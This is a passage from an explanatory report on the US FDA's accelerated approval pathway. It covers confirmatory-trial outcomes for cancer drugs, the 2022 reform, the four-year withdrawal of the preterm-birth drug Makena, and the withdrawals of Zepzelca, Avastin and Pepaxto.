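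The table gives outcomes from the first two decades alongside two counts for cancer drugs. The longer count is from Ariadna Tibau Martorell and colleagues, in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. The shorter count is from Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. Both count *indications*, or particular uses of a drug, because the FDA may approve one drug for several cancers.

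| Accelerated approvals | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 1992–2001 (52) | 85% | 12% | 4% |
| All drugs, 2002–2011 (59) | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Cancer indications, 1992–2022 (166) | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Cancer indications, 2013–2017 (46) | 63% | 22% | 15% |

These figures count FDA decisions and don't measure whether the drugs helped patients. Liu and colleagues examined both. They found 129 accelerated approvals for cancer indications between 2013 and 2023, and looked more closely at the 46 from the first five years, because those companies had had more than five years to finish a confirmatory trial. Only 43% of the 46 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, according to *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research.

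The drug had shown a benefit in 20 of the 46 conditional approvals. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, so at least nine were converted without a demonstrated benefit. Ten more were off the market for that use, and seven were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

Liu and colleagues also report that the time before withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period. Some of this apparent improvement is probably due to shorter follow-up of later approvals. An approval from 2017 could not have reached 9.9 years by 2024, so any slow withdrawals from that year had not yet happened.

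The record looks better if we count patients instead of approvals. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, received cancer drugs early through this route up to the end of 2020. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to full approval, and 17% for a use that was later withdrawn. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* reports that the route saves roughly three years, a long time for someone with advanced cancer. But by 2020 the share of patients taking drugs for uses that were later withdrawn had risen to about a quarter. The 80% also includes people who took drugs that the FDA converted without any evidence that they helped patients live longer or better.

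### Why the FDA converts more drugs than show a benefit

Under the statute, the confirmatory trial is meant to verify an effect on death, lasting harm or some "other clinical benefit", and the FDA often accepts measures that Liu and colleagues did not count. The FDA had converted 48 of the 129 approvals. It based 19 of these conversions on overall survival, 21 on *progression-free survival* (the time a patient lives before the cancer gets worse), and seven on tumour shrinkage, with or without a measure of how long it lasted. It converted one more even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

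Tumour shrinkage is hard to justify as the endpoint of a confirmatory trial. It is a standard surrogate for early approval, so a trial that measures it again may show only that the original result was not a fluke. It would still not be proven that shrinking tumours helps patients live longer or better.

A better defence of progression-free survival is that a slow cancer may take many years to kill enough patients for a comparison, and in the meantime patients will try other treatments, which blur any difference between the groups. IRIS was an extreme case. About two-thirds of the patients who started on the older treatment switched to imatinib, most of them early in the trial, so researchers could not learn much from comparing deaths between the two groups about how many lives the drug had saved. Keeping imatinib's approval conditional for that reason would have been absurd.

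Edward Cliff, an author of the 2024 study, accepts part of this defence. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, he argues that trials should emphasise survival in highly lethal cancers, such as the brain tumour glioblastoma. For slower cancers, he would look at several measures together, including good data on quality of life. This seems right, because it is hard to say what patients gain from a drug that delays tumour growth but does not help them live longer or feel better.

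Defenders of accelerated approval also point to results outside trials. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better outcomes than with existing treatments for most of the drugs studied. Most of its authors work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. This kind of comparison is also weaker than a randomised trial, because doctors may give the new drug to patients who would have done better anyway.

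A drug may still work even if trials haven't shown a benefit. Some of the trials that Liu and colleagues counted may have been too small to detect a real effect, and seven had not finished.

In about 63% of conversions to regular approval, the new approval covered a different use from the early one, often for patients at an earlier point in the same cancer. Companies have good reason to run trials for these uses, since they can lead to a larger market. But the people who received the drug first had usually run out of other treatments, so even a successful trial in healthier patients may not reveal much about them. If that trial fails, doctors still don't know whether the drug works in the group for which the FDA first approved it.

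The FDA also loses much of its power over the company when it converts a conditional approval to a full one. Cliff says it then becomes harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug. Conditional approval preserves, until conversion, some of the leverage that a regulator normally loses on the day a product goes on sale.

### Late trials and the 2022 reform

Many companies finish their confirmatory trials late. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 follow-up trials for accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2021 and found that 54% missed their due date. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a more encouraging result from Maximilian Siebert and colleagues, who looked at 88 trials that the FDA had required, or companies had promised, when it approved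 drugs between 2016 and 2023. Companies had completed 76 of them by the end of 2023. The two results can both be true because a trial that finishes late still counts as completed. Siebert's sample also includes trials other than the confirmatory ones that accelerated approval requires.

A company can avoid delay by starting the confirmatory trial before the drug goes on sale, as Novartis did. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients may see little reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Tibau Martorell and colleagues found that the median time to regular approval was 2.78 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at accelerated approval and 5.59 years if it was not. Some of that gap may arise because companies start trials early for the drugs they believe in. The calculation also leaves out drugs that never reached regular approval.

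A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a fixed time afterwards. The FDA must also specify, by the date of approval, the conditions for any study it requires, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. If it requires no study, it must publish its reasons. Companies must report progress on their studies every 180 days.

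The reform also shortened the procedure for withdrawal. The FDA can use the shorter procedure if a company fails to pursue the trial with due diligence, if the trial does not confirm the benefit, if other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, or if the company promotes it with false claims. The agency must explain its proposal, meet the company if asked, allow a written appeal and invite public comments. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company requests one and no committee has already considered the matter. Responding to the findings of Liu and colleagues, an FDA spokesperson told the AP that the agency could now withdraw such drugs "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024). The reform did not apply to withdrawals already in progress, including Makena's.

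The effect of these powers depends largely on whether officials use them. Under the law, the FDA "may" require a trial to start early and "may" withdraw a drug whose trial fails. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Accelerated approval*, reports that the FDA issued draft guidance on its new powers two years after Congress granted them. It is too early to judge the results, because a drug approved in 2023 could easily need until 2027 or later to finish its trial.

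### Tavneos

The FDA also orders studies of drugs that have regular approval, and these can go just as badly. Hilzenrath (2026) analysed federal records for KFF Health News in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* and found that many required studies were behind schedule or overdue. His main example is Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Experts at the FDA argued against approving it, partly because the manufacturer had supplied only "limited safety data". The agency approved it anyway in 2021 and told the manufacturer to run a multi-year safety study.

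The study was meant to investigate liver damage, among other side effects. By the autumn of 2025 it had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Even if none of the 21 had a liver injury, the true rate could be as high as about one in seven, by the rule of three. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

In April 2026 the FDA formally proposed to withdraw its approval of Tavneos. BioSpace's *Postmarket research* reports that US and European regulators wanted the drug off the market, while its owner, Amgen, continued to defend it and recruited Duke University researchers to reanalyse the data. Whoever is right, the FDA had identified the gap in the evidence before it approved the drug, and then let patients take it for more than four years while the gap remained.

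### Regular approval with less proof

Meanwhile, the FDA has been reducing the evidence it requires for regular approval. In February 2026 it announced that it would by default ask for one pivotal trial, the main test of whether a drug works, instead of the traditional two. The agency's leaders argued that drug research had become precise enough to make a second trial unnecessary in most cases.

Dropping the second trial makes it more likely that an ineffective drug will pass by chance. By the usual convention, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance, or one in 40, of appearing to help in any one trial, and about a one in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. A single trial can offer the same protection as two if it has to meet a much stricter threshold, and the FDA still expects other evidence to support the result. The announcement changed less than it might seem, because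 more than two-thirds of the new drugs approved in 2024 already rested on a single study, according to an analysis carried by KFF Health News (2026).

Brian Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers between 2006 and 2025, as reported in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Trials that measured tumour shrinkage as their main result accounted for 10% of approvals in the first five years and 42.6% in the last five. The share that measured overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%. A little over a quarter of the approvals were accelerated. Most were regular approvals that added a new use for an existing drug based on a surrogate endpoint.

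Once a drug has regular approval, the company no longer has to run a confirmatory trial, even if the evidence is a surrogate endpoint that would also have qualified the drug for conditional approval. The company can sell the drug for that use indefinitely without finding out whether it helps patients live longer.

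## Why did Makena stay on sale for four years after its trial failed?

Makena is an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in March 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. The FDA took 19 months to propose withdrawing it. The company then asked for a hearing, which took another two and a half years to prepare, hold and decide. The company could still make a case for the drug, partly because accelerated approval had made it hard to test on American women.

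### The first trial

Makena's active ingredient is a synthetic version of progesterone, a hormone that helps the womb sustain a pregnancy (Fortune, 2023). Women had one injection a week from the fifth month of pregnancy until 37 weeks or birth. The FDA approved it for women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a *spontaneous preterm birth*, meaning labour had started by itself before 37 weeks.

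Makena's approval rested on one trial, described in the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). (CDER is the agency's drug review centre.) Between 1999 and 2002, researchers at 19 American university centres enrolled 463 women and gave about two-thirds of them the drug and the rest a placebo. In the drug group, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% in the placebo group. The monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial early after seeing results from 351 women.

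Delaying birth is useful only if it makes the baby healthier. A few more weeks in the womb probably help a very premature baby, but the benefit is less clear for one who is nearly full term. Labour may also start early because something in the womb is harming the baby, in which case delaying birth could make matters worse. The trial was not designed to measure the babies' health. When the FDA asked for an analysis afterwards, the company counted babies who had died or had one of several serious conditions, such as severe bleeding in the brain. They made up 11.9% of the drug group and 17.2% of the control group, but chance could explain the difference.

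The 55% rate of early births in the placebo group was also much higher than the 37% the researchers had expected. They had hoped the drug would cut the rate to 25%, but women on the drug gave birth early at the rate expected without it. Random assignment should spread high-risk women evenly between the groups, so a high rate does not discredit the comparison. Still, both the FDA and its outside advisers wondered in 2006 whether the drug looked effective only because the placebo group's rate was so high.

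Those advisers voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for preventing death and illness in babies. The company had to submit its application three times. By the third, in 2010, new research had shown that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks were also at higher risk than full-term babies, which persuaded the FDA to accept the stand-in. It approved Makena on 3 February 2011, on condition that the company finish a second trial, called PROLONG.

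### Recruiting women who could already get the drug

PROLONG began in 2009 and needed 1,700 women. The FDA foresaw that a placebo trial of this size would be impossible in the United States alone once Makena was on sale there, so it asked for only 10% of the women to come from the United States and Canada. The company recruited in those two countries first.

After Makena was approved, an American woman who had already had a premature baby could join the PROLONG trial and face a one-in-three chance of getting a placebo, or she could ask her doctor for Makena. Doctors had little reason to suggest the trial, since Makena was the only approved treatment and had become standard care. At the 2022 hearing, the patients' representative on the advisory committee said that in this position she "would find a way to get it".

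American recruitment for PROLONG slowed after the approval. More than half of the American women in the trial had joined before it, within about two years of the trial's start. The company turned to recruiting in countries where Makena was not on sale, and 36% of the women came from Russia, 25% from Ukraine and only 23% from the United States. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, a review article, also attributes the poor American recruitment to the drug being part of standard care. The trial did not finish until 2018.

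Early approval therefore damaged the trial by slowing recruitment and changing who took part. Women at the highest risk had the most reason to insist on the drug, so those who agreed to a possible placebo may well have been at lower risk. The company could later argue that a trial conducted mostly in Russia and Ukraine had little relevance to its American patients.

The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way when it approves a drug. That would not have helped with Makena, because PROLONG had already been running for more than a year at approval. The number of patients already enrolled matters more. Novartis had finished enrolling patients in its imatinib trial when the drug went on sale, so it did not have to persuade anyone to join afterwards.

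### What PROLONG found

PROLONG enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries, almost four times as many as the first trial, under nearly the same entry rules. Makena failed on both main endpoints, which were birth before 35 weeks and the combined measure of death and serious illness in babies.

| Outcome | First trial, Makena | First trial, placebo | PROLONG, Makena | PROLONG, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
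| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Baby died or was seriously ill | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The published paper on PROLONG puts the last pair of figures at 5.6% and 5.0%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The trial failed to show that Makena benefits babies, and the drug no longer appeared to delay birth either. The first trial had found a 32% reduction in births before 37 weeks, but PROLONG's margin of error ruled out any reduction larger than 12%.

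### Where the four years went

The table starts on the day the company announced the trial result. Most of the dates from October 2020 onwards are in the Federal Register's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023), but 4 December 2020 comes from Witten's *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (2023).

| Date | Event | Days since previous event | What took the time |
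|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2019 | AMAG, then the drug's owner, announces that PROLONG failed | – | – |
| 29 October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 16–0 that PROLONG did not confirm a benefit to babies, and 13–3 that there is no longer substantial evidence that Makena prevents early birth | 235 | The FDA prepared for the meeting |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 342 | The centre finished its reviews and weighed the advice |
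| 14 October 2020 | AMAG asks for a hearing | 9 | AMAG had 15 days to ask |
| 4 December 2020 | AMAG files its evidence | 51 | The FDA gave AMAG extra time |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing | 257 | The FDA considered the request |
| 17–19 October 2022 | Hearing | 425 | The two sides disputed documents and procedure, and officials chose the committee and its questions |
| 19 January 2023 | The hearing officer reports | 92 | She wrote her report |
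| 6 April 2023 | Final order | 77 | Both sides had 46 days to respond, and the FDA's leaders took 31 more to decide |

Withdrawing Makena took 1,490 days. The FDA took 577 days to propose the withdrawal. The company then spent only 60 days requesting a hearing and filing its evidence, but the FDA took another 682 days to grant the hearing and start it. In total, the process that began with the company's request lasted 904 days, although it was legally an "expedited" procedure. The 2022 reform came too late to shorten it.

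Makena stayed on sale partly because the FDA's drug centre could not withdraw it on its own. The centre had to argue its case against the company before the commissioner's office. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, had worked on Makena earlier and stepped aside, so the chief scientist took her place. Celia Witten, an official from a different part of the FDA, ran the hearing.

Makena stayed on sale, so its owner kept earning revenue from it during the delay. Some doctors cut back without waiting for the FDA. The company reported that use had fallen by 45% since the failed trial, PROLONG, was published, which means more than half of the use continued.

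### The company's arguments

Covis Pharma bought AMAG after AMAG had asked for the hearing, and took over the dispute. According to Witten, Covis agreed with the FDA that PROLONG had not confirmed that Makena made babies healthier. Covis still argued that the drug should stay on sale.

Covis said that PROLONG had tested the wrong women. In the first trial 59% of the women were Black, compared with 7% in PROLONG, and Black women in the United States are at higher risk of premature birth. The women in PROLONG also differed in education, substance use and whether they had a partner. According to Covis, these differences were why only 22% of PROLONG's placebo group gave birth early.

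The drug centre accepted that the women in the two trials differed but denied that this could explain the result. A woman may be more likely to give birth early without being more likely to respond to Makena. In the first trial, the drug had seemed to work about equally well for Black women and for everyone else. If a drug cuts every woman's risk by a third, it will prevent fewer early births in a low-risk group, but the risk there should still fall by a third. In PROLONG, Makena did not help even the women at higher risk. Among those with at least two of five risk factors that the company had chosen, 23.6% on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 21.8% on the placebo.

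The centre also thought the first trial was unusual. The American women in PROLONG's placebo group had an early birth rate of 28%, close to what other American studies had found for women with a previous premature birth. No other study had a rate near the 55% in the first trial's placebo group.

Covis had a better point when it said that PROLONG was too small, given how few of the women had early births. The centre replied that the trial had a 90% chance of detecting a 30% cut in births before 37 weeks. That answers the objection for early birth but not for the babies' health. The planners had expected about 17% of babies in the placebo group to die or be seriously ill, but the rate was only 5.2%. At that rate, a trial of PROLONG's size would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the 35% reduction it was designed to find. PROLONG therefore doesn't rule out a benefit to babies, but it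 provides no evidence of one, because the babies in the Makena group did no better than those in the placebo group. It is also hard to see how the drug would protect babies if it did not delay their birth.

### Searching for the women it helped

Covis also claimed that Makena worked for a smaller group at high risk. PROLONG's protocol had listed 14 ways to divide the women, including by race, country and number of earlier premature births. The drug had shown no benefit in any of the resulting groups, and Covis then looked for others.

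In its response to the proposed withdrawal, the company picked out American clinics that had enrolled at least ten women and had an early birth rate of at least 20% in the placebo group. At these clinics, Makena seemed to cut births before 35 weeks by 48%. The centre objected that the company had chosen the clinics using results from the trial, so a doctor could not use the same rule to decide whom to treat.

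This method can also make a useless drug look effective. Suppose each clinic has ten women on a placebo, and every woman has a 15% risk of an early birth whether or not she takes the drug. By chance, at least two of the ten will give birth early at about 46% of clinics. If researchers keep only those clinics, the average rate in the placebo groups will be about 25%, while the rate on the drug will still be 15%. The drug will appear to prevent about 40% of early births.

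By the time of the hearing, Covis had switched to a different group, 87 of the 1,708 women, and to a new measure, the time from joining the trial until birth, up to 35 weeks. The centre pointed out that this measure counted a stillbirth or miscarriage the same as a live birth. Covis said that a similar group in the first trial had also benefited. However, the centre checked a related claim, that the drug worked better for women whose last baby had come very early, and found that the pattern in PROLONG did not appear in the first trial.

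Claims about subgroups are sometimes right. The cancer drug Iressa failed its confirmatory trials and later turned out to help patients whose tumours had a particular mutation. But its maker showed this with further trials, whereas Covis called its own subgroup analysis "hypothesis generating", which supports running another study but is a poor reason to keep selling the drug in the meantime.

### No alternative, and one more trial

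Makena was the only approved drug for preventing repeat premature births, and Covis warned that withdrawing it would leave women, especially Black women, without an approved treatment. It added that some would turn to versions mixed by pharmacies under looser manufacturing rules. Committee member Susan Ellenberg answered the first point at the hearing: "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The drug also carried risks, including blood clots and depression, and could require up to 20 injections. One study had found more cancer in people whose mothers took the active ingredient during pregnancy, though the centre considered this only a possible risk.

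Covis offered to run another placebo-controlled trial, mostly in the United States, while Makena stayed on sale for high-risk women. This would have recreated the conditions under which recruiting for PROLONG had been difficult. Covis produced surveys suggesting that women and doctors would be more willing to take part if the drug remained approved. In one, 78% of doctors said they were likely to recommend a placebo trial of an approved product, but the question did not specify whether the product was approved for the condition under study. The patient survey asked whether patients would take a drug that researchers were studying, but not whether they would accept a placebo.

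One committee member, Dr Eisenberg, thought withdrawal would make recruiting harder, because women would wonder why they should take a drug that the FDA had rejected. Most members disagreed with her. Witten did too, but she also thought that whether a drug stays on sale should depend mainly on its benefits and risks, not on what would help its maker run a study.

Another flaw was that the proposed trial, as Witten noted, would again have measured early birth and left the babies' health to be measured in a weaker study without random assignment. Even if the trial had succeeded, it would not have met the condition the FDA set in 2011. The centre expected any new trial to take at least a decade, by which time Makena would have been on sale for more than twenty years.

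### The votes

The committee had 15 voting members, and its experts included ten practising obstetricians. They voted on three questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did PROLONG confirm that Makena benefits babies? | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Does the evidence show that Makena reduces the risk of premature birth? | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Should Makena stay on sale during a new trial? | 1 | 14 | 0 |

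Eisenberg abstained on the second question because she thought the evidence showed neither that the drug worked nor that it didn't. Ellenberg agreed that nobody could prove the drug ineffective, but voted no, saying they were "back to square zero". Her vote fits the law better, because a company must show that its drug works before selling it. The FDA said it would not have approved Makena in 2011 if it had seen both trials. Keeping the drug on sale until somebody proved it ineffective would have rewarded the company for getting approval before the results of the second trial were in.

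Patient and medical groups were divided. Several medical organisations and groups representing minority patients backed Covis. A speaker for the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance said that evidence from women of colour in the United States should count for more than a failed trial among white women in Europe. The National Consumers League disputed that the drug had safety problems, and some mothers said it had helped them. On the other side, Adam Urato, a doctor, recalled DES, a synthetic hormone that pregnant women took for over 30 years with tragic results. Elise Erickson, a midwife and researcher, said that women who would do anything to avoid another premature birth needed more protection. Some speakers complained that others had not disclosed financial ties.

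The alliance's argument is unpersuasive because Makena did not work better for Black women in either trial. Later research has not supported it either. *Progesterone therapy for prevention of recurrent spontaneous preterm birth*, a study of minority patients' past records, also casts doubt on the first trial, although doctors may have given the drug to the women most likely to give birth early, which would make it look worse than it is. *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth* avoids this problem by pooling placebo-controlled trials, and found no significant reduction in premature births.

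### The final order

Witten recommended withdrawal in January 2023. Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reports that Covis then offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily, but wanted 21 weeks to wind down sales. That would have given a woman who had just started the injections time to finish them. According to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, the drug centre turned the offer down because it wanted the certainty of a formal order, which would remove the generic versions at the same time.

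On 6 April 2023 the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, and the chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, withdrew approval of Makena and its eight generics, effective immediately. RAPS reports that they refused the company's request for more time. According to Fortune, the FDA had never before formally forced a drug with this kind of early approval off the market, because other companies had given in once the agency made its intentions clear. It had, however, forced the maker of the cancer drug Avastin to give up one of the drug's approved uses.

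Christopher Zahn, speaking for a medical association, complained in Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) that the decision left doctors with fewer options. Califf called the lack of a proven treatment "tragic" in the FDA's announcement, but said that a drug should keep its approval only if its benefits outweigh its risks. Four years earlier, PROLONG had given the FDA good reason to doubt that Makena met this standard.

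## What makes withdrawal of other drugs fast or slow?

Zepzelca, a chemotherapy drug for small cell lung cancer, lost its accelerated approval much faster than Makena did. Its maker reported on 12 June 2026 that the confirmatory trial had failed, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September, 110 days later. The company agreed to the withdrawal and kept another approved use of the drug. But doctors had been prescribing Zepzelca for six years by then, and an earlier trial had failed within months of the accelerated approval.

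### Zepzelca's 110 days

The ASCO Post reported that the FDA approved Zepzelca on 15 June 2020 for people whose cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. Targeted Oncology's *Lurbinectedin Second-Line SCLC Indication to Be Withdrawn After LAGOON* (2026) describes the evidence, a Phase II study of 105 patients with no comparison group. Tumours shrank in 35% of patients, and the response lasted a median of 5.3 months.

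The confirmatory trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca plus the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or standard chemotherapy. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells Zepzelca in the United States, reported median survival of 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.9 on the combination and 10.7 on standard chemotherapy. The estimated risk of death was 19% higher on Zepzelca alone than on standard chemotherapy, with a confidence interval from 4% lower to 48% higher. The trial found no benefit but did not establish that the drug shortened lives.

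Jazz had grounds to contest withdrawal. Treatment caused severe side effects in 35% of patients on Zepzelca alone and 64.4% of those on chemotherapy. LAGOON also enrolled a broader group than the Phase II study, including people whose cancer had reached the brain or spinal cord, who did especially badly on the drug. Jazz pointed this out in June, much as Covis had pointed to the women in PROLONG. The defence was weak because the remaining patients did no better on Zepzelca than on chemotherapy (a median of 9.6 months against 10.7). On 3 August Jazz said it would ask the FDA to remove the use from the label.

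A second approval made it easier for Jazz to agree to the withdrawal. In October 2025 the FDA had given Zepzelca regular approval, in combination with the drug Tecentriq, for patients whose cancer had not grown during their first treatment. The withdrawal left this approval in place (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Jazz credited the approval with all of the recent growth in the drug's sales, which reached $106 million in the second quarter of 2026.

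Still, the newer use brought in only 30% to 40% of US sales, according to Fierce Pharma's *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer*. Jazz was giving up the approval behind most of its revenue from the drug, roughly $64 million to $74 million a quarter. Those sales were already shrinking, partly because of competition, and Jazz expected the withdrawal to speed up the decline.

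### The trial that failed first

The FDA could have acted years earlier. The original confirmatory trial, ATLANTIS, failed about six months after the approval. Patients who took Zepzelca with another chemotherapy drug, doxorubicin, did not live significantly longer than patients on the chemotherapy their doctors chose. In March 2022 a law firm petitioned the FDA to withdraw the approval, and the agency refused.

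The FDA gave two reasons for keeping Zepzelca on the market after the ATLANTIS trial failed, according to BioSpace's *FDA Keeps Jazz’s SCLC Treatment on the Market Despite Failed Confirmatory Trial*. The first was that the trial used 2 milligrams per square metre of body surface area, while the approved dose was 3.2, so the drug might have failed because patients got too little of it. The second was that these patients had few other treatments. The agency said that after a failed trial it looks again at "the medical need and available therapies" before deciding between withdrawal and another trial.

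The objection about the dose was reasonable, but anyone could have raised it in June 2020. ATLANTIS had been running since 2015 at the lower dose and with a second drug, so it was never well suited to confirming that Zepzelca worked alone at the higher dose. The FDA accepted the trial anyway. LAGOON, which used the right dose, did not start until late 2021 and took more than four years to produce results.

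Neither reason applied by the summer of 2026, because LAGOON had tested the approved dose and a newer drug, Imdelltra, had won full approval for previously treated patients in late 2025, as Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga, Jazz and PharmaMar lung cancer drug* notes. The withdrawal came nearly six years after the first failed trial, a longer delay than Makena's.

### Most companies give in

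Companies usually agree to withdraw a cancer drug. Before Zepzelca was added, the FDA's list of lost accelerated approvals for cancer had 31 entries, each for one use of a drug (FDA, *Withdrawn*). The agency had to force only two of those withdrawals, for Avastin and Pepaxto. It can also press several companies in a single review. During one, three companies gave up three uses in three months (Goldberg 2021, *Three companies withdraw cancer indications*).

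This kind of withdrawal often takes a few months once the bad result is public. *Industry promotion of oncology drugs with accelerated approval that failed confirmatory trials* looked at six cancer drugs and found a median of 0.3 years, or about 110 days, between the announcement of a negative result and withdrawal. The last stage of Zepzelca's withdrawal was therefore fairly typical. Companies did not always stop promoting the drugs before withdrawal. For Blenrep, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, average monthly payments to doctors were $152,417 in the year before the bad result and $119,066 between the result and withdrawal.

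GSK announced in 2022, within days of the failed trial, that it would withdraw Blenrep, even though the drug had no other approved use in the United States. After new trials succeeded, GSK brought Blenrep back in 2025 as part of a combination. A company has less reason to fight a withdrawal if it expects that it may be able to bring the drug back.

Some withdrawals are much slower. *Changes in Oncology Medication Use After Withdrawal of Accelerated Approval* (Hwang, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2025) examines three cancer drugs that lost accelerated approvals between 2020 and 2022 but stayed on the market for other uses. The first negative result came 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal came 1 to 47 months after that result. The study included only drugs that eventually lost an approval, so its figures exclude any drug that keeps its approval indefinitely after a failed trial.

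The slowest withdrawal, at 47 months, was almost certainly that of Tecentriq, the Roche drug later paired with Zepzelca, as a treatment for bladder cancer. The FDA approved this use in May 2016. Roche announced in May 2017 that the confirmatory trial had failed, a faster result than for any of the other uses, but the approval did not end until April 2021. Roche consented to the withdrawal and was earning plenty from the drug in other cancers, but the FDA had let a second trial replace the failed one, as it later did for Zepzelca.

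The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn* reports that use of all the drugs studied rose after approval and fell significantly once their trials failed, before the approvals were formally withdrawn. In breast cancer, use of Tecentriq rose by 16 patients per million before the trial failure and fell by 28 per million after it. Hwang and colleagues suggest that cancer specialists responded quickly to the evidence or that insurers stopped paying. Their data came from commercial insurance claims, so the pattern may differ for other patients.

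By then a drug may have reached many people. Al-Faruque describes another study, of three drugs that later lost approvals, which found that more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers had received one of them instead of standard care. The time to withdrawal seems to be getting shorter. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval of accelerated approval cancer drug indications* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports a median time from approval to withdrawal of 9.5 years for 1992–2013 and 3.2 years for 2014–2024. Shorter follow-up probably explains part of the drop, as with the similar fall that Liu and colleagues found. The figure also combines the time a trial takes with the time officials take to act on it.

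### When the company fights

Avastin was the first drug to lose an accelerated approval against its maker's wishes. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer on 22 February 2008, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by more than five months. In two later trials the delay was only about one to three months, and patients did not live longer. Its maker, Genentech, argued that Avastin still helped some women and asked to keep the approval while it ran another trial. The FDA held a hearing about six months after proposing withdrawal and revoked the approval on 18 November 2011. European regulators, with much the same evidence, let doctors keep using Avastin with one kind of chemotherapy.

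*FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) compares the three withdrawals the FDA had forced by then. From proposal to decision, Avastin took 11 months, Makena 30, and the myeloma drug Pepaxto about seven. Only Pepaxto fell under the shorter procedure that Congress created in 2022. Avastin and Makena both went through the older procedure, so that procedure alone does not explain why Makena took 30 months.

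Pepaxto's confirmatory trial results were unusually bad. The drug missed the main endpoint, and patients who took it appeared to die sooner than those on the comparison treatment. In September 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 that its risks outweighed its benefits. The maker, Oncopeptides, had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States but contested the withdrawal. The table shows how the withdrawal proceeded under the new procedure.

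| Event | Days since proposal |
|---|---|
| FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, 7 July 2023 | 0 |
| Oncopeptides files its written appeal | 28 |
| FDA invites public comments | 49 |
| Drug centre answers the appeal | 63 |
| The two sides meet for two hours, by video | 87 |
| Final decision, 23 February 2024 | 231 |

Oncopeptides took 28 days to write its appeal. Peter Marks, the FDA's decision-maker, took 144 days after the meeting to rule, a step for which the 2022 law sets no deadline. The agency had already let more than nine months pass between its advisers' vote and its proposal to withdraw the drug. Tobolowsky and Butler think the case would have taken even longer if the advisers had not already met, because the company could then have demanded that they meet.

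Genentech, Covis and Oncopeptides all asked to keep their approvals while they ran more studies, and the FDA turned down all three. Marks, citing Avastin, wrote that this went against what Congress intended. Yet the FDA allowed more or less the same thing for Zepzelca in 2022. The wrong dose in ATLANTIS is a fair reason for treating Zepzelca differently, but Jazz also got its extra years without a hearing, because the FDA never proposed withdrawal.

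### Unclear results and missing ones

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease in which boys lose the ability to walk and usually die young. Their muscles lack a working form of a protein called dystrophin. Sarepta Therapeutics sells drugs that make cells skip a faulty stretch of the genetic instructions and produce a shortened dystrophin. The FDA gave accelerated approval to two of these drugs, Vyondys 53 in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021, because they raised dystrophin levels.

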